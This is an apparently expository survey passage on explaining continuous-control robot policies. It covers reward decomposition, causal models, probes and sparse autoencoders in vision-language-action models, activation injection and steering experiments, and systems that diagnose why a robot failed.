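Most reward functions add up several components, such as progress, safety and effort, but a critic normally estimates only the total. In 2019, Juozapaitis and co-authors proposed learning a separate Q-value for each component in tasks with discrete actions. Subtracting one action's component values from another's shows what the agent gains and gives up by choosing one over the other.

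MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended this idea to continuous actions. Their method, SAC-D, modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, so that the critic has one output for each component. The ordinary Q-value is the weighted sum of these outputs:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

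The policy trains on this sum, so the components describe values that actually shaped its behaviour, unlike an explanation fitted afterwards.

The reward for a simulated two-legged walker can have components for moving forward, falling, motor effort and head movement. The values below are invented to compare two knee torques.

| Component | Torque 0.2 (chosen) | Torque 0.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
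| Forward progress | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Falling | −5 | −14 | −9 |
| Motor effort | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Head movement | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 27 | −4 |

The stronger torque would gain 6 in forward progress but lose 9 through a greater risk of falling. That risk alone outweighs the progress, so a short explanation can leave out effort and head movement. The table also omits a component that SAC-D has to include, the reward SAC gives the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. Because of this reward, part of a choice may serve no goal that the designer would recognise.

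The comparison is informative because 0.8 is far from 0.2. Against a torque of 0.2001, every difference would be close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore introduce a measure called influence, which doesn't require choosing an alternative. Ideally, a component's influence would be how far the best action moves when that component is removed from the reward. Computing this would mean retraining the agent, so they use the slope of the critic at the chosen action instead:

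$$I_i=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\|.$$

$Q_{\neg i}$ is the Q-value without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size, unrelated to the weight in Dong and colleagues' method. Because $Q$ is a sum, the difference is the slope of component $i$ multiplied by its weight. Suppose that, at the chosen torque, a small increase raises the value of forward progress at a rate of 12 but lowers the values of falling and effort at rates of 10 and 2. The slopes cancel, so the total has a slope of zero, and the shares of influence are 50%, 42% and 8%. Even a tiny change in torque is informative because only the ratios matter.

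A slope only describes the effect of small changes to an action, so it can't explain why the agent rejected a very different one. If a car swerves left around an obstacle because there is traffic on the right, turning slightly more or less to the left may not change the risk from that traffic. An explanation based on slopes would then assign the traffic no influence, even though it determined the direction of the swerve. Comparing each reward component for the left and right swerves would reveal that influence.

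MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the influence of reward components during one run of a walker on an obstacle course. Forward progress dominated the falling penalty except at two points. At the first, the robot risked falling into a pit. After the second, it got stuck, and the falling penalty kept it standing still. On Lunar Lander, the components for position, angle and velocity, which exist only to guide learning, kept a large influence throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest the agent may have relied on them too much.

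Component estimates can be wrong even when the agent performs well. The crash component of the lander's reward is never positive, but the critic sometimes predicted positive values for it after the agent had learned to land. The predicted landing reward was also wrong after touchdown, because the simulator delays this reward while the observations stay constant. Adding a timer to the observations greatly improved the prediction. An engineer could easily mistake such errors for facts about the agent's goals, but designers also use these errors to find faults in a task.

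An agent can learn a separate value for each reward component without performing worse. Across eight continuous-control tasks, a simple version of this method performed worse than ordinary SAC. A version that handles conflicts between the components during training did slightly better than SAC, although its scores varied more. The main limitation is that the reward must have several components, which rules out a robot rewarded only for finishing a task. The value estimates also apply only to the current policy, so a designer can't use them to predict how the agent would behave if the weights were changed and the agent retrained.

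### Causal models of what an action affects

Reward components show an action's value, but not how the action leads to the reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal model to answer "why" and "why not" questions. The model has separate equations for each action, so it needs a finite list of actions, and experts have to supply the causal graph. Other researchers have built causal explanations for interacting drivers and for agents' effects on one another.

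Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from data and allow continuous actions. The possible causes are the current state variables and the parts of the action, and the possible effects are the next state variables and outcomes such as a crash. The method draws an arrow from $u_i$ to $v_j$ only if $u_i$ still helps predict $v_j$ when all the other inputs are known:

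$$u_i\to v_j\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u_i\not\perp v_j\mid u_{-i}.$$

For example, the main engine's thrust should have an arrow to the lander's next horizontal speed, because a tilted craft pushes itself sideways. A network then learns to predict each variable from its causes, and gives each cause an influence weight that depends on the action. To explain an action, Yu and colleagues:

1. simulate the next few steps with the learned model and the agent's policy, or use recorded steps if they are available;
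2. keep only the arrows whose influence weights exceed a threshold, and at the first step drop variables that the action doesn't affect;
3. trace every path from the current state to the rewards of interest.

For the continuous lander, the causal graph was learned from 150,000 steps taken by a trained policy with added noise. In a four-step chain, thrust changed the lander's speeds, which then changed its tilt and its distance from the pad. Those two quantities determined the rewards being explained.

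The causal graph can miss causes that the agent didn't explore. Yu and colleagues found no causes for the lander coming to rest, because the policy produced too little evidence about it. In a StarCraft II task, more workers bring in more money, but the graph had no arrow from the number of workers to money because the agent had rarely tried building more workers. These gaps reflect the agent's limited experience, but a person could mistake them for facts about the world.

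The main accuracy test used an invented environment with four discrete actions. The method recovered 99.3% of the causal links, compared with 90% for influence weights without a learned graph. There is no comparable figure for continuous actions. The method also needs variables that people have already separated and named, so it can't start from camera images.

The problem of tiny alternatives comes up again when someone asks why the lander chose a thrust of 0.63 rather than 0.62, because both will usually give the same causal chain. Yu and colleagues describe a contrastive explanation that lists the variables whose values differ between the two predicted futures, but with continuous actions almost every affected variable differs slightly.

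**Errors at contacts.** Yu and colleagues' model suits smooth motion better than impacts, partly because its influence weights depend only on the action. A given thrust therefore has the same list of important causes in the air and on the ground, even though leg contact affects the lander's next speed only when the lander touches the ground.

The model also predicts each real-valued variable with a single bell curve. Suppose a falling foot is equally likely to miss the floor and continue down at 2 metres a second, or to hit it and bounce up at 1 metre a second. A bell curve fitted to these outcomes centres on a downward speed of 0.5 metres a second, which never occurs. The simulated chain continues from that speed, so it may leave out the contact and every reward that depends on it. Using recorded steps avoids this error when explaining what the robot did, but none exist for an action it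 didn't take. Yu and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy at touchdown, so the size of the error is unknown.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid predicting individual steps. They run the trained policy many times, add a small random shift to each action, and record the total reward. They then learn to summarise the states and actions of a whole episode in a single number $Z$, which should predict how the shifts change the total reward $Y$:

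$$Y=\alpha Z+\text{noise}.$$

A second learned function shows which shifts change $Z$ the most. For a table-tennis robot, small changes late in the swing might affect $Z$ more than early ones. The shifts run in the real environment or its simulator, so the method doesn't need a learned model of contacts. Kekić and colleagues report that it uncovered biases and failure modes in policies for pendulum control and robot table tennis.

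They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, a summary that exactly matches the effects of all shifts is unique apart from its scale and starting point. The proof doesn't guarantee that such a summary exists, and in practice they fit an approximate one. Small shifts cover only behaviour close to the current policy, so they could show that the robot should swing slightly later, but not that a completely different stroke would win more points.

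## Reading the internal activity of robot control networks

Causal models and counterfactuals describe how a robot's actions affect the world, but they mostly treat the network that chose those actions as a black box. To learn how the network computes a torque, researchers have to study the signals between its input and output.

Continuous actions cause fewer problems for reading internal activity than for other kinds of explanation, because a network's hidden activity consists of real numbers whether it outputs torques or chooses among four commands. The hard part is working out what those numbers mean and whether they affect the motion.

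### A rule for each neuron

In a small network, researchers can study neurons one at a time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fit a decision tree to each neuron instead of to the whole policy. They expect different neurons to handle different parts of a task. In a walking robot, one neuron might follow the phases of the gait while another responds to slipping. Their method has four steps:

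1. Run the policy and record the robot's state and the neuron's output at every step.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the neuron's output from the state.
3. Read each route from the top of the tree to a leaf as a rule, such as "the pendulum is left of upright and swinging right".
4. Train a classifier that works backwards from the neuron's output to the route.

Step 4 lets an engineer read the rule from the neuron alone, which is useful on a real robot whose sensors don't reveal the full state.

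The result is easiest to interpret when only one neuron tracks each rule. To measure this, Wang and colleagues use mutual information, $I(z;P)$, the amount by which knowing a neuron's output $z$ reduces the uncertainty about whether rule $P$ applies. Leaving out a correction for overlapping rules, the score is

$$\frac{I(z^{(1)};P)-I(z^{(2)};P)}{H(P)},$$

where $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$ are the two neurons that reveal most about $P$, and $H(P)$ is the total uncertainty. If the best neuron removes 80% of the uncertainty and the next best removes 50%, the score is 0.3. Ordinary fully connected networks averaged 0.30 in classical control (balancing a pendulum) and 0.18 in locomotion, which suggests that the walking controllers spread each rule over more neurons. In classical control, networks with higher scores also tended to have shorter rules.

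The rules in this score come from trees fitted to the same neurons, so there is no independent list of behaviours to check them against. A tree can show that a neuron follows the pendulum's swing without showing that the neuron affects the torque.

### What a blind walking robot's network retains

For larger networks, researchers often use linear probes. They freeze the trained network, record the activity $h$ of one layer, and fit a weighted sum of that activity to some quantity $y$ of interest:

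$$\hat y=w^{\top}h+b .$$

If the sum predicts $y$ well on new data, the layer contains information about $y$ in a simple form. The usual score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average value of $y$.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, probed a simulated humanoid they had trained by reinforcement learning to climb stairs without cameras or a map. The robot can detect a stair only through the stair's effect on its joints and body, so its network keeps a running memory of past observations and actions. During training, an extra output had to reconstruct the robot's speed, noise-free sensor readings, and the heights of the surrounding ground. The finished controller doesn't use this output.

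In the last hidden layer before the action, the probes recovered the previous action with an $R^2$ of 0.97, the body's forward and sideways speed with 0.76, the slope ahead with 0.66 and the terrain heights with 0.54. This layer therefore still contains information about the ground, although the robot never observes the ground directly.

The probes recovered the network's own estimate of the terrain heights with an $R^2$ of 0.92, much better than they recovered the true heights. Part of this advantage is expected, because the estimate is computed from the same memory that feeds the later layers. An investigator would still want to know the estimate, because it can be wrong when the robot acts. When a foot first struck a stair, the estimated slope was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. About 0.4 seconds later the estimate rose above 0.5, then moved back towards the true value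 as the robot established its footing.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose one hidden unit copies the height of the next stair, but every connection from that unit to the motors has a weight of zero. A probe would recover the height perfectly, but changing the unit would not change the robot's motion. In late layers, a probe could also find "terrain" where the network stores only the motion, because a robot lifts its feet higher on stairs and the signals that command a high step also reveal the stairs. Pan and colleagues therefore claim only that the information persists. To show that the network uses it, researchers need to change the activity and observe what the robot does.

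### Robot policies built on language models

Most such interventions on robots have used vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor actions. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations by expert operators. Some continue with reinforcement learning, as in SimpleVLA-RL. The VLAs discussed below, however, all learned their actions by imitation, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that learned by trial and error has had to deal with its own mistakes, and might respond differently when an object is out of place.

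Much of the evidence concerns $\pi_{0.5}$, a model with three billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces the motion. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten rounds into a sequence of 50 actions. Some other VLAs write out their reasoning in words, which may not match their internal activity.

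Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, give a clear example of information that a network encodes but doesn't act on. Using the late layers of each model that takes instructions, a linear probe could identify the kind of instruction given, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told $\pi_{0.5}$ *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. Instructions still affect the model's behavior, since an empty instruction reduced its success rate from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the same scene allows several goals.

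### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of names

A single neuron in a large network often takes part in several unrelated computations. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these into features that each mean one thing. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the activity $h$ of one layer over many runs.
2. Have an encoder score every feature in a large dictionary, keep the few highest scores and set the rest to zero.
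3. Have a decoder rebuild $h$ by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature, multiplied by its score.
4. Train both parts to make the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original.
5. Look at when each feature is active, propose a meaning, and test it by changing the feature while the robot runs.

In the version that Grant and colleagues used, steps 2 and 3 are

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W^{\top}z+b,$$

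where TopK keeps the 64 largest scores. In the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$, each $h$ contains 1,024 numbers, and the dictionary is four or eight times as large.

Step 5 is much easier in a language model, where a researcher can convert a feature's direction into the words it makes more likely or read the passages in which it is active. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that neither approach works well for robots. A feature that moves the hand three millimetres to the left has no obvious name, and its purpose may become clear only many steps later, when the gripper closes on a cup. A video of the moments when the feature is active is also ambiguous, because the cup, its position and the stage of the task tend to appear together.

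Jin and colleagues therefore relate features to events in the robot's motion. They find the fewest points on the hand's path that can be joined by straight lines while staying close to the path, and treat these points as key moments. They then group similar moments within each task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time elapsed, and keep the groups that occur in at least half of the runs. They score each feature by whether its activity spikes, rises or falls at those moments. Because the key moments are chosen only from the hand's path, the method can miss an object slipping from the gripper.

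To test the scores, the researchers set one feature at a time to zero while the robot worked in simulation. In OpenVLA, an older model with seven billion parameters, zeroing one of the five features most closely tied to events reduced success by an average of 19 percentage points. Zeroing a feature chosen for high average activity reduced it by about 4 points, and zeroing a randomly chosen one made almost no difference. Timing therefore helped identify which features mattered in that model.

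It was less useful in $\pi_{0.5}$. Removing a single feature from the backbone hardly affected success, however they chose it. In the action expert, removing almost any high-scoring feature made the robot fail, whether they had ranked features by events or by average activity. In a further test on OpenVLA and the action expert, removing features selected for events in one task harmed other tasks about as much. These features seem to help move the arm in general, so a label such as "releases the bowl" would be too specific.

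### Accurate reconstructions that make the robot fail

Researchers commonly judge a sparse autoencoder by how much of the variance in a layer's activity it reproduces, but even with a high score, the robot may not work when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. Suppose a layer has two independent signals with variances of 100 and 0.1, and only the smaller one controls the gripper. An autoencoder that drops the smaller signal still reproduces 99.9% of the variance, but the gripper no longer responds.

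Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. At layer 31, the last layer, it explained 99.5% and the success rate was 35%. OpenVLA converts each component of an action into one of 256 levels, so a small error can select the wrong level. The errors often made the model output almost no movement, so the camera image stayed the same and the robot remained stuck.

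In $\pi_{0.5}$, Grant and colleagues found that success fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when they replaced the network's activity with reconstructions from autoencoders that explained over 95% of the variance. These autoencoders averaged the activity over the 50 positions in an action sequence, then wrote the same reconstruction back to every position. This erased the differences in activity between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the average, their high score barely reflects the loss of these differences. Autoencoders that treated each position separately kept success at 81.3%.

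How researchers put the reconstruction back also matters. In small tests on three other models, the collapse disappeared when Grant and colleagues added only the autoencoder's edit to the original activity instead of replacing that activity with the reconstruction. They report no such test for $\pi_{0.5}$.

Even without averaging, there is a trade-off between describing the network's activity with few features and keeping the robot working. Across two layers and four sets of tasks, success was about 45% with 32 active features per position and 85% with 128, close to the unmodified model's 86% in the comparison runs for 128 features. But with 128, a person has four times as many features to interpret. The training method also matters, since Jin and colleagues kept success above 95% in every layer of $\pi_{0.5}$ they tested, with about 64 active features.

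*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a better measure of error. If $e$ is the reconstruction error and $g$ is the slope of the action's log-probability with respect to the activity, the measure is the average of $(e\cdot g)^2$. It gives no weight to errors that don't affect the action and a lot of weight to even small errors in a direction the action is sensitive to. In the gripper example, it would penalise the loss of the smaller signal. But because it uses a slope, it can underestimate the effect of large errors. It also doesn't capture how errors build up as the robot moves.

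### Replaying one task's activity during another

Activation injection changes much more of the network's activity at once. Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether a VLA's activity represents a task in general terms, such as "pick up the cup", or a movement to a particular place. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model successfully on task A and record the activity of certain layers at every step.
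2. Start task B, with its own instruction and scene.
3. At each step, overwrite the activity of those layers with the recording from the same step of task A.
4. Let the rest of the network run normally, and compare the robot's motion with ordinary runs of both tasks.

The robot might look for a suitable object in scene B if the activity represented a general task, but would go where the object had been in task A if it represented a place. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed task B in 2.6%. It followed task A in 52.1% of episodes with SmolVLA, a smaller model, and in 57.0% with GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots. Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn "coordinate-bound" motor programs, or movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

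**How they counted.** At each step $t$, they compared the direction of the robot's action $a_t$ with its direction in the two ordinary runs:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,a_t^{A})-\cos(a_t,a_t^{B}).$$

A positive value means that the action was closer to task A. The main figures leave out ties (values within 0.05 of zero), except for SmolVLA, which was classified episode by episode. Including ties makes no difference for $\pi_{0.5}$ but changes the results for other models considerably. Some of the figures that include ties also use the hand's velocity instead of the action.

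| Model | Followed task A, ties left out | Followed task A, ties included |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 99.6% | 99.6% (action) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% (action) |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% (action), 52.8% (hand velocity) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% (per episode, no ties) |

The measure is also not very sensitive to the order of movements. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps of task A before injecting them into $\pi_{0.5}$, 87% of episodes still counted as following task A. A high rate therefore shows that the actions pointed broadly in task A's direction, but not that they retraced its path. Grant and colleagues also compared whole paths, and 87% of 338 episodes were closer to task A. On long tasks, only 46% of 24 episodes were closer to task A. They attribute this lower figure to injected runs ending early.

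A large disturbance might push a robot into some familiar movement whatever its content. A control experiment tested this by injecting random activity of the same strength into $\pi_{0.5}$. The robot's actions were closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give, so the specific content of the recording matters. Another experiment mixed recorded and live activity. The robot followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes with 25% recorded activity, and in 34 of 35 with 50%.

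Grant and colleagues repeated the test with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a physical robot, the UR10e industrial arm, using one pair of tasks. When they injected block-stacking activity while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. With the two tasks swapped, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials and reached for it but failed to grasp it in the other eight. The arm never did the uninstructed task without injection, and did it only once in 48 trials when they injected random activity. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, where it closed on empty air or picked up another block that was there.

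These results are less surprising given where the recording was injected. The action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ has 18 layers, and the recording replaced the output of the last two. Only the final conversion into actions comes after them, so the network had almost no opportunity to adapt the movement to scene B. Grant and colleagues report that, in a check, replacing these outputs and reusing the original random noise reproduced task A's action exactly. They also reused the noise on the physical arm. That test was therefore close to replaying the recorded movement, which would take the arm to the old position whatever the network represents about objects. Injecting random activity doesn't control for this, because random activity contains no recorded movement.

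The physical trials also include evidence against the stronger claim that the policy normally ignores where objects are. Without injection, and with the matching instruction, the same policy reached for the object in its new position. Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program.

The lower rates for other models may partly reflect a weaker intervention. In SmolVLA, the injection replaced only what one component of each layer adds to the signal and left the rest intact. SmolVLA's rate of 52.1% could therefore mean that it represents tasks differently, or that more of the live signal remained.

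Ordinary runs give the coordinate-bound account some independent support. According to Grant and colleagues, moving objects in the LIBERO-PRO benchmark reduced the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own tests, changing the object named in the instruction had no significant effect on where the hand ended up. But a robot can also miss a moved object because it sees the object poorly, and another team that observed similar failures on physical robots blames changes in the visual part of the network. Injecting activity earlier in the action expert would be a fairer test, because later layers could still respond to the new scene. Shifting the whole simulated world, including the robot, would test whether the coordinates are absolute, but Grant and colleagues did not try this.

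In their experiments on the backbone, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then took a single direction from runs with the real instruction and added it to the activity at the instruction's positions in one early layer. With this edit, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 for filler alone, 6 for a random direction and 2 for a direction from another task. All the later layers still processed the live images, so this is good evidence that the early backbone encodes the goal and that the rest of the model uses it. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. They tested the edit only with scenes and tasks the model had been trained on, and never against a competing instruction.

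### Changing a robot's behaviour through its features

Researchers also edit features to steer a robot, for example to make it move faster or lift an object higher. This also tests whether a feature is named correctly, because a feature called "fast" should speed the robot up.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, partly avoid the naming problem by using the language a VLA inherits from its earlier training. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed direction to the network's activity, which can be translated into the words it makes more likely. They selected neurons associated with words for fast or slow movement and held their activity at a constant level. Over ten simulated tasks in OpenVLA, the "fast" neurons produced on average 28% more hand movement than the "slow" ones. The difference was statistically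 significant in all ten matched comparisons, though its size ranged from negligible to large.

This approach needs no extra training data, but it works only in layers that share their activity space with a vocabulary. The separate action expert in $\pi_{0.5}$ outputs motion, so its neurons can't be converted into words. Even in layers that do share a space with a vocabulary, the words can mislead, since a neuron associated with "up" may have kept that meaning from text without helping to raise the arm. Häon and colleagues found that activating "up" neurons only in early layers hardly moved the hand, while activating them in late layers moved it about twelve times as far.

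Jin and colleagues steered the action expert directly by amplifying sparse-autoencoder features. In each of two simulated tasks, amplifying one feature by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher on average, and every trial still succeeded. This shows finer control than making a task fail. But in one of the tasks, the feature came from the random comparison group rather than their ranking by events, so finding a feature that changes the lift didn't depend on knowing what the feature meant.

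They also tried steering a physical arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features in the last layer moved the hand further from the requested chips, but they could not reliably choose which colour it approached. In simulation, the success rate changed from near zero to normal over a narrow range of feature strengths. They restricted the range of strengths on the real robot because a slightly excessive edit could cause large, unstable movements near people.

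Several other 2026 studies report more control over goals. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and co-authors changed which object $\pi_{0.5}$ chose on a physical robot when it had no instruction, and Buurmeijer and co-authors changed both its grasp and its choice of object. Grant and colleagues object that editing one feature can't show whether it represents an object or the object's usual position, because the two varied together in training. Moving the objects after choosing the feature would distinguish these possibilities. Poupart and colleagues propose applying such tools to teams of agents, where a feature might also represent a teammate's usual position.

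Part of the difficulty may come from treating every feature as a single direction, which can represent how much of something is present but not where it lies. For example, the position of a hand moving around a circle needs at least two numbers. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover the circle with several features, each active on one arc, and a researcher must then discover that they belong together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* instead represents each feature as a vector of three numbers. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows where the hand is on the circle.

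The study compared the two kinds of feature in MolmoAct2, another VLA, using about 52 million recorded activations. The model saw two objects at opposite ends of a table, and the researchers edited features to redirect its planned reach from the requested object to the other. They also replaced the activity itself, and scored each edit by how much of that effect it reproduced.

| What the edited activity represents | Three-coordinate features: number used and effect | Single-direction features: number used and effect |
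|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 2.15, 83.8% | 3.50, 81.9% |
| The image | 20.40, 84.6% | 36.25, 97.3% |
| The target position | 1.00, 99.7% | 1.00, 98.2% |

The three-coordinate features were fewer, but each contains three adjustable numbers. Redirecting the reach through the object's name therefore took more than six numbers, compared with 3.5 for the sparse autoencoder. Redirecting it through the image took 61, compared with 36, and had a smaller effect. On this test, the main benefit is that related numbers are already grouped, so a person doesn't have to find the connection. The scores also cover only the first sequence of actions the model planned. A closed-loop test is needed to show that the arm reaches the other object and can still grasp it.

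## What a robot tells people: stated reasoning and accounts of failure

An engineer with access to a robot's network can probe its internal activity, but a nurse or warehouse worker beside the robot can only ask it what happened. In a video game, the reason for an action lies in the policy, because the game carries out every command exactly. A robot's commands pass through motors and fingers, and its observations come from sensors that can be wrong or late, so it can drop a cup even though its policy gave a sensible command.

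### Why the cup fell

If a robot arm trained in simulation drops a full cup while carrying it to a shelf, the drop could have at least six causes, each of which leaves different evidence.

| Source of the fault | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The network ordered the gripper to open too early | The log contains the order, and the readings behind it were correct and recent |
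| Sensor | A faulty reading placed the cup over the shelf too soon | The log contains the order, but another sensor contradicts the reading |
| Delay | The readings were correct but old | Timestamps show a long gap between a reading and the command based on it |
| Motor | The fingers opened or weakened without an order | Finger position or motor current departs from the command |
| Contact | The cup hit the edge of the shelf | A force sensor or microphone recorded a knock before the cup fell |
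| Simulator | The policy learned a grip that was strong enough only in simulation | The same commands hold the cup in the simulator but drop it on the robot |

To find out why a robot dropped an object, an investigator could start with the gripper commands. If the network never commanded the fingers to open, the more likely causes are a motor fault, a collision or a weak grip. If it did command them to open, the investigator can correct the suspect sensor reading and rerun the network on the recorded moment. If the network now keeps the gripper closed, a sensor fault is the likely cause. Delays also matter because the arm keeps moving. At half a metre a second, an image that is 120 milliseconds old shows the hand 6 centimetres from its current position.

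The simulator is the hardest cause to recognise, because every part of the robot may have worked as designed. Two fingers that each press with force $N$ can hold a cup of weight $W$ if

$$2\mu N\ge W,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between finger and cup. A full cup of 0.4 kilograms weighs 3.9 newtons. If the simulator uses $\mu=0.6$, a press of 4 newtons can hold 4.8 newtons, so the policy learns that 4 is enough. If the real cup has $\mu=0.4$, the same press can hold only 3.2 newtons and the cup slides out. Attribution could show which inputs led the policy to press with 4 newtons, but not why 4 newtons was too little. In their overview of the field, Baier and colleagues list as an open question how to account for events that a system's model did not capture, and the slippery cup is one of them.

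### Answers from rules and messages for helpers

Early methods for answering questions about robot controllers covered only the policy. In 2017, Hayes and Shah published a method that, as Baier and colleagues describe it, generates symbolic rules to summarise a whole policy. A program could use a rule such as "if the gripper holds a cup and the cup is over the shelf, open the gripper" to answer "when do you let go?" or "what do you do at the shelf?" But the rule wouldn't help it answer "why did you drop the cup?" if a motor had failed, because the rule describes what the policy normally does.

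*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studied what people without technical training need to know when a robot stops mid-task. A simulated wheeled robot with one arm had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. One group of participants got no explanation, and four other groups each got a different kind of message. If an object was hidden, for example, the shortest message was only that the robot could not find it. Longer messages added the reason (something hid the object from view), the last action the robot had completed, or both.

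Messages with both helped people most in identifying the cause and choosing a remedy. In an earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), people chose remedies significantly better when told the reason for the failure than when told only which action had failed. Das and colleagues also trained a network to write the messages from the robot's state. In a second user study, its messages worked as well as the hand-written ones, even in an office that was not in the training data.

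These results cover failures that a layperson can fix, such as an object out of reach. The researchers assumed the robot's plan was sound and produced the failures in a simulator, where the cause is easy to establish. Someone would have to find the cause of the dropped cup before any message could state it.

### Language models as investigators

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, used a language model to find the cause from a robot's recordings. Their system works in four steps:

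1. Convert the camera images into lists of objects, their states and their positions, and label any sounds.
2. Keep the moments when a list changes, a sound starts or stops, or a step of the plan ends.
3. Ask the language model whether each step of the plan achieved its goal.
4. At the first failed step, show the model the earlier events and ask for the cause. If every step succeeded but the task failed, ask what was wrong with the plan.

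In one simulated run, the robot tried to put a pot of water on a stove 44 seconds into the task, but its gripper was empty. The event list included the sound of something falling at 36 seconds, so the model generated the correct explanation that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

Liu and colleagues also tested the system on 30 failures that a person staged by steering a real robot arm. Human judges found the explanation correct and informative for 69% of failed actions (11 of 16) and 79% of faulty plans (11 of 14). Without sound, the figure for failed actions dropped to 50%, a difference of only three cases. In simulation, where the system received perfect information about objects, it explained 88% of failed actions and 84% of faulty plans. After a failed action in simulation, a language model's recovery plan succeeded 79% of the time with the explanation and 42% without it.

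However, "the robot dropped the pot" does not explain why the grip failed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is less effective for failures of low-level control, which would include drops caused by a weak motor or a slippery pot.

Later systems changed the inputs and the training data. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) introduced a system that narrates a robot's experience as it works and uses the narration to explain failures. The paper compared it with REFLECT, an older system, which was at a disadvantage because the test robot had no microphone. According to *FailSafe* (2025), two other systems, AHA and RoboFAC, get their examples of failure by disturbing key poses of a simulated robot. Every example therefore has a known cause, but the causes are limited to disturbances the developers thought of. *FailSafe* also points out that these systems suggest corrections in words,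 which current VLAs cannot directly apply, and argues for generating recovery movements instead.

### When the failure began

*RoboFAC* (2025) reported that general-purpose multimodal models often struggle to analyse a robot's errors if they haven't been trained specifically on robot data. Newer models usually recognise that a task has failed, but are much worse at identifying when it started to go wrong. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the dropped cup. The gripper lets go too early, at 13.7 seconds, but the spill isn't visible until 16.4 seconds, and the robot carries on with its task.

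ProTracer finds such moments from body signals, which here are the positions of the hand and the opening of the gripper. It reduces them to a few symbols, such as "opening", "closing" or "still" for the gripper, and divides the run into segments in which the symbols stay the same as far as possible. The cost of a segment from time $s$ up to time $e$ is

$$C(s,e)=\sum_c\min_v\sum_{t=s}^{e-1}\mathbf{1}[x_t^c\ne v],$$

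where $x_t^c$ is the symbol for signal $c$ at time $t$. The cost counts the readings that differ from the most common symbol in the segment. If the gripper is still for 60 readings and then opens for 10, a single segment costs 10, but two segments cost nothing. The method therefore places a boundary at the moment of release. Fixed rules then describe the body's movements in sentences, and a vision-language model combines them with images from the boundaries to give a diagnosis.

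Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested ProTracer on recordings averaging 12 seconds. They compared it with its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with two systems built for robot failures, KITE and ViFailback. KITE selects images by visual motion, and ViFailback had been trained on similar recordings.

| System and input | Start of failure found within half a second | Type of failure correct |
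|---|---|---|
| ProTracer, images and body signals | 71% | 73% |
| ProTracer without body signals | 31% | 57% |
| ProTracer without images | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini, video only | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini, video and raw body signals | 48% | 60% |
| ViFailback | 46% | 58% |
| KITE | 15% | 36% |

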